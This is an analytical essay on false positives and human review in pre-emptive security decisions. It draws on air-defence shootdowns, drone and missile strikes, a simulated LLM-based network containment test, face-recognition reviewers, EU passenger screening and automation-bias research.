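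The crew will also be more confident by then. If the aircraft gives no sign of being harmless for four minutes, p rises from 70% to about 85%, because most harmless aircraft would have given one. This estimate depends on the 20% figure being accurate. If the pilot cannot hear the ship's warnings, silence is much weaker evidence of a threat.

### What air-defence crews saw and believed

Official inquiries into air-defence errors provide some of the best evidence on fast decisions, partly because the equipment often records what the crew could have seen. The table covers four cases in which crews shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

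| Aircraft | Time to decide | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | About 4 minutes from the captain's first warning, with under 1 minute at the end | A climbing aircraft sending a civilian code, after one brief military signal | A descending F-14 fighter | 290 |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile | An anti-radiation missile | 2 |
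| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Unclear, but the second battery's detection came seconds after the first | A ballistic missile | A ballistic missile | 1 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | About 10 seconds, according to an Iranian commander | A target in the wrong direction | An incoming missile | 176 |

The crew that shot down the Iran Air flight misread equipment that was largely right, whereas in the two 2003 cases the equipment misidentified the aircraft and the crews accepted the result.

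### Iran Air 655

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with data recorded by their ship, the cruiser USS Vincennes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and Captain Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds later.

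The first error concerned the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers radio queries with an identifying code. Early in the flight, an operator received one military signal, matching a code that Iranian F-14s had been using, and announced an F-14. The signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the query at the airport and the equipment did not automatically move its search area with a target. The ship never received the military signal again, but the crew continued to label the aircraft an F-14.

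Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. The extra time should have helped, since the airliner was climbing steadily on its assigned route. But shortly before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

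The petty officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer who passed the reports to Rogers had the same reading in front of him but did not look at it. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large shared display, which could not show altitude in real time.

Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure of a story rejects data that do not fit it. In terms of the waiting rule, checking the ship's instruments had a good chance of clearing the airliner, but the captain got the information from people who had already made up their minds. More time helps only if someone uses it to look at the evidence again, and glancing at the altitude reading would have taken a second or two.

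Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive. He argued that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 label the crew would have treated it as "unidentified assumed hostile" anyway.

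Crowe's argument helps Rogers, but it makes the crew's procedure look worse. If neither correcting the altitude nor removing the F-14 label would have changed the decision, almost nothing except a radio reply or a change of course could have saved the airliner. Crowe faulted the flight for not monitoring the international distress channel, but if its pilots were not listening, their silence was poor evidence that they were hostile.

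The crew had strong reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with missiles, killing 37 sailors. Revised rules then stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding.

There is reason for caution about the inquiry's view of who was to blame. American officers were investigating an American ship, Iran held the flight recorder and the list of victims, and Crowe put most of the responsibility on Iran. The finding about altitude is more secure because the ship's recordings contradicted its crew.

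### Patriot in Iraq

Someone on the Vincennes could have corrected a mistaken belief by looking at the console, but the crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was looking at a console that displayed incorrect information.

The crew operated a Patriot battery, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at it. The software recognised such missiles by their flight profile, using broad criteria based on models from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. A Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait met those criteria.

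The aircraft's transponder did not respond to the battery's query. It had probably lost power without any warning to the two airmen. The battery could not send a second kind of query, which used codes that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded the codes into its system. Part of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

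The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Of the cases here, this is the clearest one in which waiting would probably have worked, although the crew could not have known how much risk it was taking. The army had trained such crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

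That training made sense for a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the training was a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare classification error was likely to happen eventually.

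American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of how soldiers work with the system. That is a precision of 82%, far higher than in the airport example, but it combines different types of alert. The only target those units engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to calculate an error rate for anti-radiation missile alerts, and the nine successes against ballistic missiles are little evidence of how reliable those alerts are.

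The army had been warned that the software could misclassify targets. Hawley says it did so in a series of operational tests, but that this information never reached the crews' training. Crews who did not know the software made this kind of mistake had no particular reason to use part of their minute to look for one.

People might also have died if the drill had been slower. The Defense Science Board counted at least eight of the nine missile engagements as successes, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The evidence therefore supports different drills for different alerts more than a general instruction to slow down. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would reduce the risk without using any of the crew's minute.

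### A second battery with the same mistake

Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, over central Iraq. More people took part in the decision this time. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

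Like the overlapping tests in the airport example, the second battery apparently added little evidence, since it was the same kind of system tracking the same aircraft. The pilot's planned route would have been better evidence, but the command centre may not have had time to get it.

The problem has outlasted that generation of equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea (TWZ, *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The carrier's group had been under real attack and shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones. Both airmen survived.

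### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences were expecting retaliation for missiles Iran had just fired at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. One unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had taken off from Tehran minutes earlier.

According to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, Iran's initial report found that the unit's system was misaligned by 107 degrees and so gave the wrong direction for the aircraft. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) adds that the operator fired without authorisation. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

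If that is right, the operator could have checked little in the time available. But the people who set up the system could have checked its alignment before the night's first alert, and officials who expected an attack could have closed the airspace to airliners. When a decision takes seconds, most of the protection for harmless targets has to be in place beforehand. Iran came close to admitting this in its final report. Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity* quotes the report's statement that the layers of protection "proved to be ineffective" after an unanticipated error in identifying threats.

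Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and it did not accept responsibility until several days after the crash. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, the prime minister says that Canadian intelligence had shown that an Iranian missile was responsible before Iran admitted it. This confirms what hit the aircraft, but the account of the misalignment and the operator's reasoning comes from Iran.

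### Eight hours in Kabul

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces expected another attack. They had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. They followed one for about eight hours before destroying it with a missile, so lack of time cannot explain the mistake. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who was among the dead, worked for an American aid organisation.

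Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, presented the findings of an inquiry that November. He found no violation of the law and blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team had connected the car with the expected attack early in the day and interpreted the driver's later actions on that assumption. Video also showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, but visible to someone who was looking.

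The waiting rule explains why eight hours of footage did so little good. Waiting has value only if c is above zero, meaning that new evidence could clear a harmless target. A bomber and an aid worker might both drive around the city, stop at buildings and load containers, so hours of such footage could not tell them apart, but a call to the driver's employer might have.

Waiting can even make a team's judgment worse. Suppose a team starts with a 10% belief that the driver is an attacker, then watches 20 ordinary events that are not evidence either way. If it mistakenly treats each event as 1.2 times as likely for an attacker as for anyone else, its belief rises to 81%. Each increase seems small, and a team that has watched for eight hours will probably feel more certain than one that has watched for eight minutes.

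Said recommended ways to counter confirmation bias, including assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions. Such a person would have been useful on the Vincennes too, though a challenge that takes five minutes doesn't help a crew with only one minute to decide.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

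A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN council to which the mission reports. The Pentagon has not released its own investigation, but Bloomberg described its findings in September 2026 after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials, none of whom agreed to be named.

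By their account, the main error was an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Builders had finished walling the school off by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the targeting database. The strike on the school was therefore a wrong-fact error, like one caused by an outdated watchlist entry.

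If the officials are right, AI tools played a limited part. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence for military planners. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Trusting the software to do this check, when nobody had established that it did, is a form of automation bias. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Central Command's commander said that humans made the final targeting decisions.

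Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if the software was not at fault, it is still unclear whether the military had assigned anyone to find stale records.

Speed probably contributed more to the Minab school strike than the software's output did. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. After staffing cuts, nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site.

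Under the waiting rule, this haste is hard to justify for a building. A ship's crew has no time to check again when a missile is coming, but a compound that had been in the database for years would still be there the next day. A recent satellite image would have had a good chance of showing the school. Delaying the strike would have had a real drawback, since a surprise attack is much less effective in stages because soldiers leave their bases once the bombing starts. But commanders could have checked the image before the war began.

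A slower process might not have caught the error either, since the record had been wrong for years without wartime pressure to act quickly. Software could also make checking faster, which would raise c without using more time. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

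### Automatic containment in a simulated network

None of the real cases shows what would have happened under a different rule for acting, but a simulation can run the same attacks twice, once with people making the decisions and once without. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports this comparison for network security, using an artificial company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems.

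The simulated company has 200 employees. Software searches the company's logs for suspicious events, combines them into alerts and passes these to a language model. The model labels each alert malicious, benign or in need of review, with a confidence level. In the test of responses, 73 attacks took place over a day and a half. The detection software raised alerts on only 39 of them, so no policy for handling alerts could contain the other 34.

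| | A person reviews every alert | The model acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Under the automatic policy, the system isolated the affected account or machine if the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed the alert if the model classified it as benign, and a person reviewed the rest. The system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless targets, such as an engineer working on an emergency. A stricter version that required 95% confidence took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful on average. The share of wrongful actions fell only from about 13% to 9%, because the model often assigned very high confidence to wrong classifications.

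Automation contained attacks three times as fast but contained about half as many. A related test of how two Google models closed alerts suggests why it contained fewer. Each model removed about 90% of the false alerts, but the first also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that included evidence of a real attack, and the second closed 31. As a result, 12 of the 39 detected attacks had no alert left for anyone to see with the first model, and 17 had none with the second.

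Which policy is better depends on how quickly attacks do their damage. Suppose every attack does damage at a steady rate for T minutes, and every containment takes exactly the median time, 28.7 minutes with human review and 8.9 with automation. Human review then prevents 32 × (T − 28.7) minutes of damage, and automation prevents 17 × (T − 8.9). The two are equal when T is about 51 minutes. An intruder who finishes in half an hour has done nearly all the damage before a person steps in, so automation prevents more. If intruders spend days looking for secrets, human review prevents more because it catches 32 attacks instead of 17. This comparison leaves out wrongful actions and the analysts' time.

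Under the automatic policy in the table, the model isolates machines, which saves time, but it also closes alerts, which causes some attacks to be missed. As a middle option, a company could let the model isolate a laptop immediately and have a person check the alerts it classifies as benign, although that would bring back much of the reviewing.

Canale tested another way of limiting the model, in which a fixed rule bypasses it and sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, the rule sent analysts 102 of the 127 detected attacks, and the model missed none of the other 25. In three new periods, it missed four. The whole system detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that nobody had tuned the detection rules for, so quick containment would not have helped with most of those.

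The simulated conditions are easier than real ones in some ways. Every system keeps complete logs, and the software can nearly always match people to their devices and accounts. The simulation models the human reviewer as a delay drawn from a working-hours pattern, which poorly reflects how a tired analyst with 76 alerts to read would work. The results may also change with the model, the prompt and the company.

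The least realistic feature is the number of attacks, about 49 a day against 200 people. Of the automatic system's 16 daily actions, 14 were correct, largely because attacks were so common. If attacks were a hundred times rarer but the harmless look-alikes, the software and the threshold stayed the same, the system would take 0.14 correct actions a day and still take two wrongful ones. About 93% of its actions would then hit harmless targets.

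## What human review catches and what it misses

Most pre-emptive systems have a person review alerts before anyone acts on them, and agencies often describe this review as the main protection against false positives. How well it works varies widely. Reviewers in European passenger screening have rejected more than 80% of automated matches. In a Michigan benefits system, 44% of the fraud findings that people helped make were wrong.

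### What a reviewer adds

Reviewers are most useful when they have evidence that the software did not, such as a passport or a call to an employer. The team that followed Zemari Ahmadi's car around Kabul had eight hours to look for such evidence, but it only kept watching the car. Reviewers also need time to examine the evidence, which the Patriot crews lacked, and the power to refuse. A refusal also has to reach the people who act. At a Maryland high school in 2025, staff cancelled a false gun alert, but armed police came anyway.

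Suppose the software flags a share f of harmless people and a share s of real threats. A reviewer then approves a share r of the false alerts and a share t of the correct ones. After the review, f × r of the harmless people and s × t of the real threats still face action. The review therefore multiplies the ratio of correct alerts to false ones by t / r.

In the airport example, the software flagged 9.9 attackers and 10,000 harmless travellers. A reviewer who approves 90% of the correct alerts and 9% of the false ones has a t / r of 10 and approves action against about 8.9 attackers and 900 harmless travellers. Precision rises from 0.1% to about 1%. A reviewer who tosses a coin has a t / r of 1 and halves both the wrongful actions and the attackers caught. The agency could get the same result by ignoring every second alert.

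Reviewers are easy to overestimate because r concerns only the software's mistakes. Someone who can tell most strangers apart may do much worse on pairs that the software has picked out for looking alike. Like any second test, review helps only to the extent that the reviewer's mistakes differ from the software's.

### 801 people check face-recognition errors

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured r directly in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They ran four commercial face-recognition algorithms on 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. These four thresholds divide false matches into three bands, from loose to strict. The researchers took the three pairs that the algorithm scored as most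 alike from each band, excluding twins, and added three pairs that showed the same person.

The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet and rated them on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. They had no time limit, and nobody told them what the algorithm had decided. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

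Reviewers approved 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. The paper's other statistics imply about 10% in the middle band. Reviewers recognised only 67% of the true matches. (The paper's discussion says at one point that detection of false matches fell by more than half at the strict setting. By its own results, detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, and it was the share of mistakes getting through that more than doubled.)

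A strict threshold removes the easy mistakes first. The false matches that remain involve people who look very alike to both the software and most humans. The table shows the product of the two error rates, which estimates how often a false match gets past both the software and the human reviewers.

| Software's false-match rate | Wrong matches per 10 million pairs of different people | Share that reviewers approve | Wrong matches left after review |
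|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 8.5% | 850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 10% | about 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 21% | 21 |

These totals are approximate because each row applies one band's approval rate to every false match above the threshold, though about nine tenths of those matches fall in that band.

The strict threshold is still far better. Even without a reviewer, it lets through 100 wrong matches, compared with 850 for the loosest threshold with a reviewer. But the reviewer contributes less at the strict threshold, removing 79 wrong matches instead of 9,150, and t / r falls from about 8 to about 3. An agency that tightened its threshold this way would harm fewer people, but it would be wrong to keep assuming that its staff catch nine mistakes in ten, because they would now catch about eight.

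The strict threshold added few misses, because none of the four algorithms missed more than about 1% of true matches at any setting. The reviewers rejected a third of the true matches they saw. Those were the true pairs that the algorithms had scored lowest, so reviewers would probably reject a smaller share of ordinary true pairs. A sensible agency would also treat "not sure" as a reason to ask for identification instead of letting the person go.

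The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but reviewers missed some algorithms' mistakes more often than others'. In the strictest band, the published statistics imply that reviewers approved about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from the worst. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers take this difference into account. That is a good idea, but the evidence is thin because each algorithm supplied only three pairs to each band, so one pair of near-doubles could explain much of the gap. With 801 reviewers, the study's estimates are very precise for the 39 pairs of faces it used, but much less precise for other pairs.

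The researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band, which probably makes the reviewers look worse than they would on a typical mistake. Other features of the study make them look better. The photographs were clear and frontal, unlike most street footage. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". In real work, the reviewer usually knows that the software has declared a match.

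### European passenger screening

Officials who screen air passengers in the European Union can consult other records and have a day or more to do it. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit 24 to 48 hours before departure. Software compares the data with police databases and can also check it against preset criteria, such as an oddly long and expensive route or luggage that does not suit the length of the trip. An official must review each match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

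According to a review by the European Commission (2020), the software picked out 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and the units forwarded 0.11%. For every million passengers, officials discarded 4,800 of 5,900 matches, or 81%. In 2018 the software picked out 0.25% and officials confirmed 0.04%, so they discarded 84% of matches.

The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on these figures in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), a Belgian challenge to the Directive decided on 21 June 2022. In paragraph 106 of the judgment, the Court found that at least five in six of the people the software identified in both years had been wrongly identified. Five sixths is 83%, so the 2019 figure falls slightly short.

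Some of the discarded matches were cases of mistaken identity. The European Commission gives the example of a passenger who has the same name as someone in a database. Booking data are unverified, since passengers or travel agents type in most of them. Kuşkonmaz (2026) explains in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling* that European policymakers came to see passport data, which airlines also collect, as a way to prevent such errors. The volunteers with the tablets did not have independent evidence like a passport number.

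The figures are from the Directive's early years and may not reflect today's rate. They also show how many matches officials rejected, not how many they should have rejected. The unit may have discarded a match for a dangerous passenger or referred a harmless passenger to the police, so both r and t are unknown.

### What the court required of reviewers

Human review was an important reason the court upheld the Directive. The court wrote in paragraph 124 that, with so many false positives, the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the later check by people. The privacy group EDRi disagrees, arguing in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the error rate should itself have been ample evidence that the screening is unsuitable.

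The harm caused by the error rate depends on what happens to people before the review. A match that an official discards is usually only a wasted alert, but the official has still opened an innocent person's travel record. The European Commission accepts that this is a greater intrusion than storing the record. The intrusion is small for any one passenger but affects nearly 5,000 in every million. EDRi's argument would be stronger if reviewers passed on most of these matches.

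The judgment therefore requires officials to check each match individually by non-automated means. They may pass on a name only if they have grounds for reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime, and they must also check for discriminatory results. Each unit must have clear, objective criteria for the review, so that its officials treat similar passengers alike, and must document both the automated match and the check. Authorities that receive a name may not make a decision that seriously affects the person based on the automated result alone. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities should follow the reviewer's conclusion.

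They must also ensure that the person can understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that this duty is absent from the Directive's text.

The court also excluded self-learning systems, meaning software that can change its own criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. It based this partly on the Directive's wording, which refers to "pre-determined" criteria. It also reasoned that if no one can understand why a program matched a passenger, the official's review could become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court.

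Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls this a de facto ban on machine learning. The court's wording is arguably narrower, since a model that analysts train once and then leave alone does not change its own criteria. But the court's concern about opacity applies to that model too, and an agency that could not explain its matches would have a weak legal case.

An official can clear up a case of mistaken identity without knowing why the software flagged someone. But if it flagged a pattern of travel, the official can't check for an innocent explanation without knowing which pattern it was.

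### When reviewers know the machine's answer

The volunteers in the face-matching study could not show automation bias, because they never saw the algorithm's decision. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that reviewers who do see it may favour it even when other information contradicts it. Some people instead reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Automation bias raises r because the reviewer approves more false alerts, and algorithm aversion lowers t because the reviewer rejects more correct ones.

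*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system, and the experiment tested whether the advice changed their answers.

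People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

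The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Far more people have used AI since the study, so the shape of the curve is probably more useful now than estimates of where particular populations fall on it.

In a newer study, reported in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken AI system as 702 members of the public with similar backgrounds. The cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and more often checked the tool's confidence in its answer.

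The comparison doesn't fully support the headline, because the researchers did not train one group of cadets and leave another untrained. The difference could partly reflect who gets into West Point. Horowitz, who also worked on this study, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the American military.

Military writers tend to worry more about automation bias than about aversion. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* puts automation bias first among the dangers of people working with military AI. But an experiment on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, described by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, found strong evidence of aversion instead, especially when an attack might kill many civilians. For the test, the researchers built a replica of an AI system that the military uses to help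 choose targets. Features that explained the system's advice reduced the aversion.

Reducing officers' aversion to advice helps only if the advice is good. If an explanation leads them to approve more correct targets (raising t) but also more wrong ones (raising r), they may be no better at telling the two apart.

### Twenty seconds for each target

*"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, describes a very different kind of review during the war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously. They said that a system called Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

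The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% were right, and then approved wide use of the list. After that, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the sample's error rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

Checking that a target is male can catch very few of those mistakes. Abraham's sources said the system sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, or people with the same name as a militant. A man in any of these groups would pass the check, so for him r is 1 and the review has no effect.

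The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own orders.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not published records of the checks. The experiment on Israeli personnel does not settle it either, because soldiers who distrust an algorithm in a test may still approve its targets in a war if their commanders want many strikes and do not ask for a proper check. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research finding that time pressure increases automation bias, and a reviewer with 20 seconds has little time to find new evidence.

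### Fraud findings and bail decisions

Two older cases from civilian government give clearer numbers. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that checked benefit claims for discrepancies and could issue fraud findings without any employee reviewing the case. Penalties were up to four times the disputed amount. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from that period.

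The software made 40,195 findings alone, of which 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which an employee had some involvement. There were about 0.18 correct findings for every wrong one with the software alone, and about 1.27 with an employee involved. If the two groups of cases had been alike, the employees would have improved the ratio about sevenfold.

The cases employees handled may have differed from the rest, since nobody assigned them at random, and they may have had better evidence. Even so, a process that is wrong 44% of the time is a poor basis for accusing someone of fraud, and nearly 10,000 people faced a false accusation that an employee had played some part in. If 85% of the cases that reach a reviewer are false, the reviewer has to be extremely accurate for the results to be acceptable.

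The best evidence on whether people are right to override an algorithm comes from American bail judges. In many courts, an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining a defendant before trial, and the judge can override it. These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by using differences between judges who received similar cases.

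"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to especially vivid facts. The power to refuse therefore does little good unless the reviewer knows something that the software does not. The records predate today's AI systems, but the finding fits the newer evidence.

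### Can required oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green objects to laws that treat human review as a sufficient safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring it can therefore do harm, by reassuring officials and the public about an algorithm the agency should not be using, and by letting the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails.

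The passenger-screening judgment gives this objection some support. The court upheld the system even though more than four in five matches were wrong, partly because officials would check them. It had figures on how many matches the officials discarded, but none on how accurate their decisions were.

Agencies that already use these systems have good reason to keep the reviewers. Without them, the police would have received 5,900 names per million passengers in 2019 instead of 1,100, and Michigan's findings were far less reliable when the software worked alone. This evidence is compatible with Green's argument, which does not call for full automation. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works before they adopt it, and wants the public to have a say in the decision.

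Green is right about who should bear the burden of proof. A reviewer whose r and t nobody has measured could be as good as the best bail judges, no better than chance, or anywhere in between. Measuring r and t is not especially hard for mistaken identity. An agency can add test cases with known answers to the reviewers' normal work and count how many they get right, much as the face-matching study did. Forecasts of future violence often have no known answers, so laws that rely on human review require the most trust in reviewers' accuracy where it is hardest to test.

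### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Reviewers might do better with fewer cases, and one way to give them fewer is two-threshold routing. The software dismisses every case that scores below a lower threshold, acts on every case above an upper one, and sends the rest to people. Muric and Minton (2026) analyse this method mathematically in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*.

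If a case with score p has a probability p of being a threat, the software's best guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer would remove that error. The benefit is greatest when p is 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so an agency that wants the most correct decisions from a limited staff should send them the cases closest to 0.5. Widening the range of scores sent for review helps less each time, because the software is less likely to be wrong about the added cases.

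In security, false positives and missed threats rarely do equal harm, so the band of scores sent for review should centre on the threshold for acting instead of on 50%. Suppose a bank loses $2,000 if it ignores a real fraud and does $500 of harm if it freezes an honest customer's account. Without a reviewer, it should freeze an account when the probability of fraud is above 20%. If a review costs $20 and the reviewer is always right, the bank should review every account with a probability between 1% and 96%.

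Now give the bank a reviewer with the error rates from the strictest face-matching band, who approves 67% of correct alerts and 21% of false ones. Reviewing an account is better than ignoring it when

p × 0.67 × $2,000 − (1 − p) × 0.21 × $500 > $20

and better than freezing it automatically when

(1 − p) × 0.79 × $500 − p × 0.33 × $2,000 > $20

The first condition holds above about 9% and the second below about 36%. The reviewer's mistakes shrink the useful band from 95 percentage points to 27. Above 36%, the reviewer would release so many fraudsters that the bank does better to freeze the account without review. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers and scores that match the true probabilities in their simulations, so real agencies should expect less from this method than the simulations suggest.

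The method's riskiest assumption is that confident scores are correct. If software is confident and wrong, as the language model in the simulated network often was, its mistakes fall above the upper threshold and no person sees them. An agency using this method therefore also needs to check a random sample of the automatic decisions. For air passengers in the European Union, software cannot act on high scores by itself, because an official has to review every match. A unit could still let software dismiss the weakest ones.

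### Two reviewers instead of one

The European Union's AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition in a street. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

The reviewers in the strictest face-matching band approved 21% of false matches. If two of them made mistakes independently, both would approve only about 4%. But some pairs of faces fool nearly everyone, so reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the false matches fooled nobody and the other half each fooled 42% of reviewers, the average would still be 21%, but two reviewers would both approve about 9%. If the second reviewer saw the first one's answer and simply agreed, the figure would stay at 21%.

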